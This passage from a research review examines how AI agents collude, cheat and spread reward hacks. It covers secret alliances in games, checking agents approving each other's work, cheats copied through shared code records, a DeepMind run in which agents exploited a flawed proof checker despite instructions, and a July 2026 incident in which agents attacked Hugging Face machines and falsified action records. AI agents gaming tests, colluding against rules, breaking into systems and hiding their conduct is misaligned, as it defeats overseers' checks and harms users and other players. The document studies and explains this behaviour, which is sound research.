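Agents with a private channel used it this way. About three-quarters of their 1,869 messages included a promise not to challenge, and about four-fifths revealed the sender's cards. Their rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%. They bluffed only a little more often than before, but their average score rose from about ten points a game to 32.

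This hurt the other two players, most visibly in Cleanup. Once the alliance had formed, their scores nearly stopped rising, and they almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing other players, a move that puts a rival out of action for five steps. Zeng and Rudzicz measured how evenly the players shared the rewards, on a scale where 1 means equal shares. In Cleanup, the figure was 0.94 without a tool, 0.79 with the hints and 0.67 with the private channel. The corresponding figures in Liar's Bar were 0.74, 0.69 and 0.60. All of these results come from small open models, the newest from 2024, so a stronger model might exploit an alliance better or defend itself better against one.

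It is rational for competitors to trade help when other players are present, as in a contest with many entrants, because those other players bear most of the loss from making a competitor stronger.

Zeng and Rudzicz offered the tools to twelve models and described them as secret and unfair. Ten models accepted at least 98% of the time, and the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer. But when they described the same private tools without calling them unfair, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the tools under the unfair description and accepted them under the neutral one.

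Moral warnings deterred most of the larger models. When the offer raised ethical concerns, all eight larger models and one of the four small ones accepted at most 16% of the time. The other three small models accepted between 55% and 100% of the time. Adding a warning about penalties, such as disqualification, reduced their acceptance rates to between 33% and 65%. But Mixtral-8×7B refused the hints every time when the offer raised only ethical concerns, and accepted them about half the time when it also mentioned penalties.

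Accepting the offer didn't always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time, but 97% of the time it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, and Claude refused every invitation. A player that cared about the return should have preferred a partner likely to say yes, but GPT-4.1 had no record of Claude's refusals, so its choice was a poor guess and not evidence that it didn't want an ally.

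### What happened when the return changed

Only the checking game has a test that removed a return and held nearly everything else fixed. Cahyono told colluding pairs that they would receive no more rewards, so they no longer had anything to gain by breaking the rule. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
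|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained fine of ten points for accepting without the log | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same fine with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Removing the reward barely changed how often DeepSeek and Gemini colluded. GPT-6 Luna colluded less on average, but only eight of its 15 pairs colluded less, which could be chance. An agent that accepted a summary for the sake of future points should have gone back to the rule. These agents seem to have learned that a summary was good enough and kept accepting summaries after the reward was gone. Cahyono studied only pairs that had colluded within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might also stop sooner.

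The results with fines support the same conclusion. If 87% of the work was correct, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, a fine of ten points made accepting without the log worth −1.3 points on average and rejecting worth 1.3. The agents saw only that their points were lower, and most kept accepting without the log. GPT-6 Luna largely stopped when it was also told what it had done wrong, so the explanation affected it more than the points did.

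The past reward still mattered, because no pair began to collude without it. In a small pilot with GPT-6 Luna, agents remembered only their most recent episodes. After the rewards stopped, they colluded only as long as they still remembered rewarded episodes.

Zeng and Rudzicz did not come as close to removing the return. In one version, they dropped the instruction to maximize survival and points but kept the scoring, so an ally was worth as much as before. All eight open models accepted as often as they had with the instruction. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. In another version, they offered tools that were available to every player and so gave no one an advantage. Eleven of the twelve models accepted these at least 95% of the time, and ten of those eleven had accepted the secret tools about as often. Because these ten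 accepted nearly every offer of either kind, their answers can't show whether the advantage affected their choices.

The results from the two models that had refused the unfair offers are more informative. When the experimenters described both kinds of tool in neutral wording, these models accepted the secret tools 49% to 100% of the time and harmless tools for analysis or guidance at most 37% of the time. They may therefore have accepted the secret tools because these gave them an advantage that others lacked. But the tools also did different things, and the experimenters offered neither model the same private channel without the benefit.

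AE Studio's threat of replacement made the return worth more to agents, who could get it with or without the threat. The rise from 19% to 34% is the best sign in these experiments that agents take more risks for a return that matters more to them. But the rise can't show that they would have kept the token and left the script alone if the forum had offered them nothing.

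## How cheats spread through a shared record of work

In the experiments so far, an agent helped another by doing something for it, such as editing a file, sending a message or approving its work. Agents can also learn from one another without doing anything for each other. Biologists distinguish a signal, which one animal sends to influence another to the benefit of both, from a cue, which benefits only the receiver. *Social signalling as a framework for second-person neuroscience* gives the example of the carbon dioxide a person breathes out, which is a cue to a hungry mosquito.

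An agent's finished work can be a cue too. The agent submits code to pass its task. A program then copies the code into a record that other agents can open, and anyone who reads it learns how the agent passed. The cost of sharing, c, is practically zero, and the agent never has to decide whether to share.

### Problems with one faulty test

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such records in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. About four-fifths of the agents were instances of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. The study counted an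 agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program usually labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Since correct code could not pass them, an accepted entry was almost certainly a cheat.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty, so they can't have learned it from teammates. Vaid traced most of the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents that received this sentence cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that didn't receive it.

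Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams that saw one were not chosen at random. A team with a tempting problem was more likely to produce a cheat in the first round and also more likely to cheat later. In other experiments, Vaid avoided this difficulty by planting the cheats. The table gives the share of agents that cheated.

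| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat accounted for most of the spread. Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Other agents could learn the cheat from the code alone, so the agent that wrote it didn't need to promote it. When a planted cheater also recommended its approach in the team chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing.

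### A method or a permission

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may copy a cheat because the record shows them code that works when their own correct solutions keep failing. Or they may take an accepted cheat as a sign that the group tolerates cheating. If only the first explanation were true, the code's label in the record would not affect the copying.

The odds that an agent copied a cheat were about 22 times as high when the record labelled the cheat accepted as when it was rejected, unlabelled, or accepted and later overturned. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% after a single line was added to the record, stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had received a penalty. The risk of a penalty may therefore explain part of the fall.

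But 68% is a high rate for a cheat that the system had disavowed, and most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The record then showed 172 agents how to cheat, with hardly any sign of approval, and 59 of them (34%) cheated.

An accepted label is also evidence to an agent that cheating is rewarded. A selfish agent would respond to the reward whether or not it felt it had permission, and most of the label experiments can't separate the two motives. Vaid came closer by adding a note to the accepted record admitting that the test was faulty. The cheat would still have passed and earned the same reward, but GPT-4.1's rate of copying it fell from 86% to 44%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 61% to 32%. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate fell less, from 95% to 81%. At least the first two models responded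 to what the graders seemed to want as well as to what would pass.

Vaid also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs of permission to cheat in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The scale ran from 0 for an agent working alone to 1 for an agent told that it may cheat. Agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labeled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without labels. The margins of error overlap, so the label may have added little to the effect of seeing a teammate cheat.

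Another way to separate the explanations is to give agents no solution to copy. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) put 1,260 agents in teams of three and gave each agent a different impossible coding task. A scripted fourth member either posted that it had cheated and that everyone did so, posted that it had left the test failing and reported it, or posted nothing. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% with a silent teammate, 66.2% with a cheating one and 55.7% with an honest one.

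The effect was much larger in DeepSeek V4 Pro than these averages suggest. It cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% with a cheating one and 45% with an honest one. Most of its agents evidently knew how to cheat without being shown, so the main effect of the teammate's message can't have been to teach them how. Several other models behaved the same way whatever the teammate did. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, usually before the teammate had posted, and never read the message. The two Claude models never cheated, and they told the user about the cheating teammate in most of their reports.

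Agents also repeated the teammate's excuse. Of those that cheated after the cheating message, 13.7% called it normal or common practice, compared with 3.4% of those that cheated when the teammate was silent. Some described cheating as "the team norm", although they had heard from only one member. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) found something similar outside programming. News of what had happened to other agents, such as escaping an audit, was among the signals that led twelve models to break a purchasing rule.

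Some evidence points the other way. In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), every version of the prompt described the forbidden way to make a contradictory test pass, so all the agents had the method. In 104 runs, the prompt added that another agent had used it. No agent followed that example, whether or not the other agent had been caught. In 52 runs, the prompt falsely claimed that a person in charge had given permission, and three agents broke the rule. Three is a small number, but it suggests that explicit permission can lead agents to cheat when a method and an example do not. However, Zhang counted only changes to the test file, and most of the runs used instructions that warned agents not to treat a peer's behaviour as authorization. Agents that read a sentence about a cheat may also be less likely to use it than agents that see working code.

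Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Learning how to cheat matters most to an agent that is stuck, and approval matters most to one that could already cheat but hesitates.

### When a cheat multiplies and when it dies out

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating spreads. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 other planted agents submitted honest code. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

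Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. A follow-up experiment suggests that they did so because they had seen honest agents fail. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. The honest agents had followed the rule, but others could still learn from their failures that correct code would not pass.

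On the networks' second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again had a planted cheater. A cheat may therefore fail to spread even when every agent can see it.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, give a condition for growth. Suppose each agent reads k pieces of code that passed, and a small fraction x of that code consists of cheats. The agent's chance of seeing exactly one cheat is about kx. If seeing one makes it cheat successfully with probability θ, it produces a cheat in about kθx of its attempts. If it passes honestly with probability u, cheats make up about kθx/u of the passing code it leaves for the next agent. Each step therefore multiplies the share of cheats by

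R = kθ/u.

Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1, at least while cheats are rare. With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, R is 0.625 on a task that agents solve honestly 80% of the time and 2 on a task that they solve honestly 25% of the time. Honest solutions slow the spread by reducing cheats' share of the record, but this can't happen on a task that no honest solution can pass.

Hu and colleagues tested such chains of agents. They trained small models until the models cheated, then gave ordinary agents examples of passing code that those models had written for other tasks. Each later agent learned only from the one before it. On hard tasks, one kind of cheat became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents after the original cheater was gone. In their code comments, the agents also defended the cheat more often and more persuasively. In a separate test, an agent combined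 several coders' submissions into one. It almost never kept a cheat if an honest coder's code had also passed, as one would expect if agents copy cheats mainly because they have no other method.

The models that copied most were not the ones Vaid's results would suggest. With five examples in view, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 74% of tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 16%, so versions from one developer differed a lot. GPT-5.5 cheated on 0.2% with five examples, but when its first attempt failed and it could see the error and try again, it cheated on 15% of those tasks with three examples and 25% with ten.

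Seeing an accepted cheat may also lead an agent to cheat on different work. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen one were then given a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Most of the effect disappeared without the first agent's memory, as it did in Cahyono's pairs that approved each other's work.

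### Warnings from honest agents

An honest agent can also discourage cheating by warning others through the team's channels. Vaid planted chat messages that named the faulty test and reminded agents of the rule. When an unlabelled record contained a cheat, one such warning reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. In a larger team with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

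Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. With the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled and 82% when it was accepted. When an honest agent left a note about the faulty test above its own code in an accepted record, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note.

Because Vaid planted the warnings, these results don't show how often agents would warn others of their own accord. In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, they rarely did. Agents posted anything in the chat in only nine of the 140 teams with a cheating teammate. Two Claude Opus agents urged the teammate to tell its user about the cheat, but agents sent most objections to their own users, and the rest of the team could not read them.

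### A hundred agents on mathematics problems

In a study by Google DeepMind, agents started cheating and protesting without any planted messages. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematics problems, ranging from simple exercises to open conjectures. A program checked the proofs, and the instructions warned that any attempt to get round it would earn no credit. Agents could write on a public board or message one another privately, and the system put every successful submission in a library that all of them could read.

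The agents correctly solved 37 problems in 57 minutes. Then one agent, prover-theta, found a flaw in the checking program. Its submission exploiting the flaw passed and went into the library, and in the next 27 minutes the group "solved" the remaining 34 problems. The cheat spread first through the library and later also through messages.

| What agents did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Used the cheat despite the instructions | 9% |
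| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed it | 62% |

Each solved problem disappeared from the pool, so other agents could no longer take it. If prover-theta wanted credit for itself, it would have done best to keep the flaw secret and work through the remaining problems alone. Sharing its method carried a large rivalry loss, but prover-theta couldn't avoid this because the library published the method anyway. Agents did choose to send the later messages, but Clark doesn't report what they expected to gain.

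Competition also changed the minds of some agents that had hesitated to cheat. Some saw cheats pass and concluded that the threat of losing credit was a bluff. Others were working honestly on problems when they lost them to cheaters that had put in a fraction of the effort. The more its rivals cheat, the less such an agent can gain from honest work, whatever it thinks the group permits.

The agents that refused tried several ways to stop the cheating. One, prover-beta, warned others privately, filed bug reports and said it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored integrity. Another, prover-rho, announced on the public board that agents had solved all the problems with hacks. A third asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had used the cheat, proposed repairs to the checking program.

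None of this worked. Nobody was watching the feedback channel during the run, and the agents could not challenge a proof or remove one from the library. The checking program had also already accepted the cheats, and in Vaid's experiments warnings had the least effect after that had happened. But this was a single run with no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the cheating agents, which were copies of the same model, learned from the library and how many found the flaw themselves.

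### Spread without a bargain

When a system publishes everybody's work, c is close to zero, so almost any chance of a return would make sharing worthwhile. More importantly, the agent doesn't choose whether to share, so the hope of a return can't influence that choice. Prover-theta's cheat would have reached the library whether the agent was generous, selfish or hoping for a favour. The spread of a cheat is therefore not evidence of a bargain between agents.

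Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar example in a market, where agents sold the same goods and each tried to maximize its own profit. They had no way to talk to one another, but they matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. A seller has to post a price to sell anything, so it can't avoid informing its rivals. Copies of a model may also make the same choice without exchanging any information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave a branch of their code exactly the same name.

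Evidence of a bargain has to come from actions an agent could have skipped, such as writing instructions for others, choosing whom to tell, or refusing those that never reply. The agents on the July 2026 board wrote to one another deliberately, but copying probably also played a part. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that one of them justified continuing the attack by citing "peers doing it". Anderson adds that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The example of others may therefore have encouraged them to do what they were already inclined to do.

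## Competing explanations of why AI agents help one another

The agents on the July 2026 board chose to help one another, unlike agents whose code ends up in a shared record. Researchers and commentators have offered at least five explanations. The agents may have expected help in return, seen themselves as parts of a group, needed the same means to reach their goals, learned teamwork from shared rewards in training, or expected similar agents to choose as they did. Several of these explanations could be true of one agent, but each predicts that a different change in the agent's situation would make it stop helping.

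### What the agents wrote about their motives

The July agents wrote out their reasoning before they acted, so their transcripts are the obvious place to look for motives. Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to tag the reasons given by each of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
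| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the collective, or reciprocity | 21 |

The counts add up to 367 because an agent could have several reasons. Only three of the 100 agents lacked the scorer tag, so at least 18 of the 21 in the last row also wanted information about the scorer. The two reasons are compatible, since that information would have helped both an agent and its peers. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's machines hoped to find records of other attempts at its task, and added that it could "help broader ecosystem". When Sol had to pick one main motive for each agent,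 it picked information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

The table therefore doesn't divide the agents into 21 altruists and 79 selfish ones. The last row also combines reciprocity with helping peers and strengthening the collective, so it can't distinguish between explanations that predict different behaviour. The table covers reasons for joining an attack, which may differ from the reasons for answering a stranger's question. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't have time to inspect the tags carefully.

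Better tags would still depend on what agents choose to write. The July agents showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning, even while they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but an agent can leave out a motive without meaning to deceive. Perrault and Wilder measured how often this happens in their simulated economy. They changed one condition, such as whether future partners would see a model's choices, and checked how much of the change in behaviour came from responses that mentioned that condition. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change usually came from such responses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, they had only summaries of the reasoning, which barely reflected some changes in behaviour.

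Models can also leave out things they have read. In one condition, the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. GLM 5.3 mentioned an evaluation or simulation in 46% of those responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in 29%, while Sol did so in only four of 400 responses across all conditions. An agent's failure to mention a motive is therefore weak evidence that it didn't have one.

### Help in the hope of a return

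A commenter on *When Models Identify as a Swarm* described the board as "I scratch your back, you scratch my back". The commenter argued that training normally rewards an agent for its own success, and that even an agent working under another agent has its own part of the job to finish. On this view, an agent has no reason to value its peers' success in itself, but it may help them because they might help it.

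If agents help because they expect something in return, they should help less when a return becomes unlikely. Perrault and Wilder found partial support for this. With an audience of future partners, Sol and GLM 5.3 both gave partners more credits and more of the tasks the partners preferred. But the audience didn't make Sol more willing to accept its own shutdown for a partner's benefit, so reputation seems to have encouraged only small favours. Fable was generous with or without an audience.

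Agents on the July board rarely made explicit trades, and some took risks whose results they would never see. One agent asked itself whether a peer's success would improve its own score. It concluded that helping would be altruistic, but that it had enough budget to help anyway. File owners in FavorBench also did favours for partners that had nothing to give back.

A defender of this view could say that the agents were keeping the board useful, without expecting a return from anyone in particular. This is hard to refute, but I don't find it convincing, because one reply among more than 70,000 messages and files does little to keep a board going, and an agent about to stop gains nothing if the board survives.

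### Seeing oneself as part of a group

The post argues that the agents' word for their group may have changed how they behaved. It relies on *The Artificial Self*, a paper about identity in AI systems, which claims that a system's picture of itself causes behaviour. A model can identify with its weights, a single run or a whole family of models, and a conversation can change which one it identifies with. If so, a message addressed to a "swarm" may lead the agent that reads it to see itself as a member and write its own messages in the same way, which would spread the idea.

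According to the post, the transcripts should show collective language becoming more common over time, and agents that use it deferring more to the group. Agents that say "swarm" may also behave differently from those that say "collective" or "peers". The post's examples come from a few excerpts that OpenAI showed at Black Hat, which are too few to test these predictions.

Some evidence favours the idea. Sol treated a partner called a "continuation" differently from one called a "fork", which shows that a single word about the partner can matter a great deal. Luo and colleagues also note that, according to OpenAI, the July incident happened partly because agents adopted goals from one another.

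Other evidence suggests that the word "swarm" matters less than the post implies. Agents on the German wiki shared answers although hardly any of them used it. One July agent used it as soon as it found the board, reasoning "Wow huge distributed agent swarm", and then wondered which job to join. It can't have picked up the label from a long exchange with the others, and may have been describing what it saw. Even if the proposed checks found that agents with collective language helped more, those agents might have started helping before they used the language.

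### Needing the same means

The same author's *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds* uses instrumental convergence to predict what a group will work on. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as resources or access. The post considers groups whose members have different goals that don't conflict. Two agents can cooperate on anything useful to both. As more agents with other goals join, fewer things are useful to everybody, and those that remain are useful for almost any goal. The larger group can also attempt more ambitious projects.

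A general method is worth developing when a group has enough different tasks. Suppose that finding a way to pass one particular task takes ten hours of work, and finding a method that works on every task takes 500. A group with 20 different tasks needs only 200 hours to handle them one by one. With 100 different tasks it would need 1,000, so the general method would save 500 hours. Adding more agents with the same tasks doesn't change this comparison, although a bigger group can more easily spare 500 hours. Whether a group prefers to work on a general method should therefore depend on how varied its tasks are.

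This fits well with the July board's shift from particular tasks to general ways of fooling the scorer, and with the small teams formed by agents with identical tasks. The post also predicts that groups will improve their means of communication and will prefer resources they can share freely, such as administrator credentials, to ones they have to divide, such as money. That fits the July agents' mailboxes, their shared credentials, and the outside computer they broke into for easier internet access.

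But most of the tasks on the board had no known solution. A lone agent with such a task would also have given up on it and turned to the scorer, and PHASEONE10841 had started looking for other routes before any other agents joined it. So the shift may reflect what agents learned about their tasks as much as the growth of the group.

Commenters on the post also objected that agents that dislike where the group is heading might organize against it, and that agents will fight over means that are useful to everybody but can't be shared, such as sole control of a system. The argument also doesn't explain why any individual agent would help, because an agent that needs a general method can still wait for others to find it.

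### Shared rewards in training

Another hypothesis, proposed on LessWrong after the incident, is that developers trained the agents in teams and rewarded every member for the team's results. An agent trained this way would learn to give up its own success whenever doing so improved the team's results. It might keep doing so in a test that scores each agent separately.

An agent trained on the team's total would learn to value a peer's pass exactly as much as its own. Agent 49903's refusal fits this hypothesis, because it thought the others would learn very little from its test. The hypothesis can't easily explain an agent that makes a sacrifice because a recruiter presses it, when the group has little to gain.

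OpenAI's view is that the improvised channels grew out of teamwork exercises. This supports the idea that training played a role, but it doesn't establish that the agents shared a reward, because they might instead have learned to carry out other agents' assignments. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate could explain why agents treated messages on the board as instructions.

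Nobody appears to have tested the hypothesis directly. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Avalon-M1*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a small company, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists and they all talk through a message board. Every agent runs on the same weights, and the training rewards all of them for the joint result, without estimating each agent's contribution.

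As training went on, agents reasoned more about one another and offered more help. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. But when Zarov and colleagues tested the model on problems of collective action, cooperation didn't improve uniformly, and it varied with incentives and enforcement. Shared rewards evidently don't make a model cooperate everywhere. The agents also had no individual scores to give up during training.

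The training also made the agents less likely, in two of three scenarios, to report problems to humans outside the company, which bears on the July incident. They still almost always refused harmful actions. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because nothing in the training rewarded it, but they didn't test that.

A smaller piece of evidence comes from *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, where rewarding only the team's final result improved three small models' combined scores on seven collaboration tasks they had not trained on. So some teamwork carries over to new tasks. However, a model can learn to work well with others without becoming willing to lose anything for them.

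Supporters of the hypothesis also cite experiments by Anthropic in which agents worked together less smoothly than the July agents. This comparison is weak because some of the agents in those experiments had incompatible goals, while the July agents did not.

### Expecting similar agents to choose alike

Suppose A and B are copies of one model, and each must decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to help the other. If copies nearly always choose alike, A's decision to help is evidence that B is helping too. Evidential decision theory takes this evidence into account, but causal decision theory ignores it because A's choice can't affect B's. Under causal decision theory, A should refuse, since refusing leaves A better off whether or not B helps.

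Let s be the chance that B would switch from refusing to helping if A did. Switching loses A the cost c and brings the benefit b with probability s, so it pays when

s ≥ c/b.

This threshold is the same as the one for repeated exchange, except that it depends on how alike the agents are instead of on a later meeting. With c = 1 and b = 10, A should help if s is at least 0.1, even if the two never meet again.

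In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason this way. They had nine models play five games, including a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, and told each model how similar it was to the other player on a scale from 0% to 100%. They collected ten answers from each model at each score. When given no score, every model except the older GPT-4o refused to cooperate almost every time.

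With a score, six of the nine models always refused at 0% and always helped at 100%, becoming fully cooperative between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT 5.4 mini refused at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 helped 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, which no simple theory explains. GPT-4o mixed helping and refusing throughout.

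The formula gives a threshold of 50% for this game, a little below where the models switched. Some models may instead have treated the score s as the probability that the other player makes the same choice, and 1 − s as the probability that it makes the opposite choice. A player who refuses would then still have a 1 − s chance of receiving b, which raises the threshold to (1 + c/b)/2, or 75%. Kundu and colleagues found a few examples of this reading, though models more often assumed that a player who didn't match them would refuse.

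The models' reasoning suggests that similarity gave them a selfish reason to help. They regularly mentioned their own payoff but rarely the two players' combined payoff. As the similarity score rose, they argued more often that similar players would reach the same conclusion, in up to 96% of cases. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment in which cooperation depended on whether the other player would reason the same way, not on whether it was the same model. This is evidence against the explanation that the models cooperated out of loyalty to their own kind.

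The source of the score made little difference to whether the models cooperated, though. Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from one of ten sources, ranging from moral dilemmas to random coin tosses. Gemini and Claude cooperated even when told that it came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated coin-toss scores as meaningless, but even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Three models cooperated when told only that a score existed and was unavailable. Some of the effect may therefore come from the suggestion of closeness rather than from any calculation.

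Perrault and Wilder also tested for this reasoning by telling models that the choice would be simulated many times and that success meant a high average number of credits. A model that expected its copies to choose as it did should then have favoured them. Fable did, valuing credits for its copies above credits for other models, but Sol and GLM 5.3 became less cooperative overall.

It is hard to know how far any of this applies to the July board. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and they often immediately understood messages of a few cryptic words. Wijk and colleagues think this may be because the agents were so similar. That made communication easier, but it doesn't show that similarity gave them a reason to help one another. In Kundu and colleagues' game, cooperation based on similarity also became much harder to achieve when there were more than two players, and the board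 had hundreds of agents.

Similarity can even make agents less effective when they need to do different things. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups of Sol agents completed an average of 5.1 jobs when all nine saw the same number in their prompts, and 7.25 when each saw a different number. The numbers carried no instructions and only gave the copies a basis for acting differently.

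### Agents that serve different users

If copies of a model helped one another out of loyalty or likeness alone, they should do so even when they work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) partially tests this by comparing a single agent that served every user with a team of agents that each served one. The users had to share a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The teams did worse in all four settings, which covered 77 scenarios.

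The gap was widest with the computing budget. A single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team of Opus agents that could send messages and 7% for a team that couldn't. Agents also became passive in larger teams. In teams of four GPT-5.6 Sol agents, 82% of the agents took some action, but in teams of sixteen only 25% did. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus agents never did.

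This is very different from the July board, where Sol agents worked readily with strangers. One reason is that an agent can share knowledge and still have it, but computing time it gives up for a peer is taken from its own user. But cancelling a peer's job isn't always selfish. Runs with such interference usually had better group results than runs of the same scenario without it.

Much of the failure came from unread messages and unclear instructions rather than unwillingness to help. In one setting, agents placed group orders and bookings for their users. A user's special request almost always reached the inbox of the agent placing the order, but the agent read it before committing in only about half to two-thirds of cases. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and made agents read their messages first, 73% of the Opus runs and 62% of the Claude Sonnet 5 runs succeeded. At the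 clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus team's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. The results show that being copies of each other isn't enough to make agents cooperate well, though the agents may still have wanted to.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment changes something that matters under one explanation and keeps everything else the same. The table applies when every agent has a task it could pass, so that it gives something up by helping.

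| What to change | What to hold fixed | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a later meeting | Cost of helping, description of the partner | Expected return: more help once the chance passes c/b |
| Whether the prompt says "swarm" or "other users" | Tasks, scores, messages | Collective identity: more help under "swarm" |
| Whether agents have one task or many different ones | Group size, difficulty | Common means: more work on general methods when tasks differ |
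| Whether training rewards an agent's own score or the team's | Starting model, tasks, tools | Training: only team-trained agents give up their own score |
| Whether the partner usually makes the same choices | Scores, no later meeting | Likeness: more help for a partner that chooses alike |

An experimenter can test whether agents help in order to get help back by varying the stated chance that they will meet again, using values above and below the threshold at which the expected return outweighs the loss. If helping takes one point from an agent and gives its partner ten, the experimenter could try 2%, 5%, 20% and 50%. An agent that wants a return should start helping somewhere between 5% and 20%, while under the other explanations the rate of helping should stay about the same. The agent has to believe the stated chance and know that its partner stops helping those who refuse. By the usual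 statistical standards, distinguishing a helping rate of 50% from one of 30% takes about 90 runs in each condition.

Likeness and collective identity are harder to separate, because calling the partner a copy suggests both. One way to separate them is to let the copy receive help but make no choices. A's choice is then no evidence of what the copy will choose, so likeness gives A no reason to help, but a sense of belonging still does. Another test pairs A with an agent from a different developer that has made the same choices as A in 95% of past games. Likeness predicts that A will help this partner, but collective identity doesn't.

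The training experiment needs a third group of agents, which developers reward for carrying out other agents' assignments. When helping would ruin an agent's own task, agents trained on the team's score should respond to how much the others would gain, while agents trained on assignments should respond to how firmly somebody asks. Both groups then need to take the test in which agents are scored separately and won't meet again. Researchers outside the large developers could start from the training recipe that Zarov and colleagues have published.
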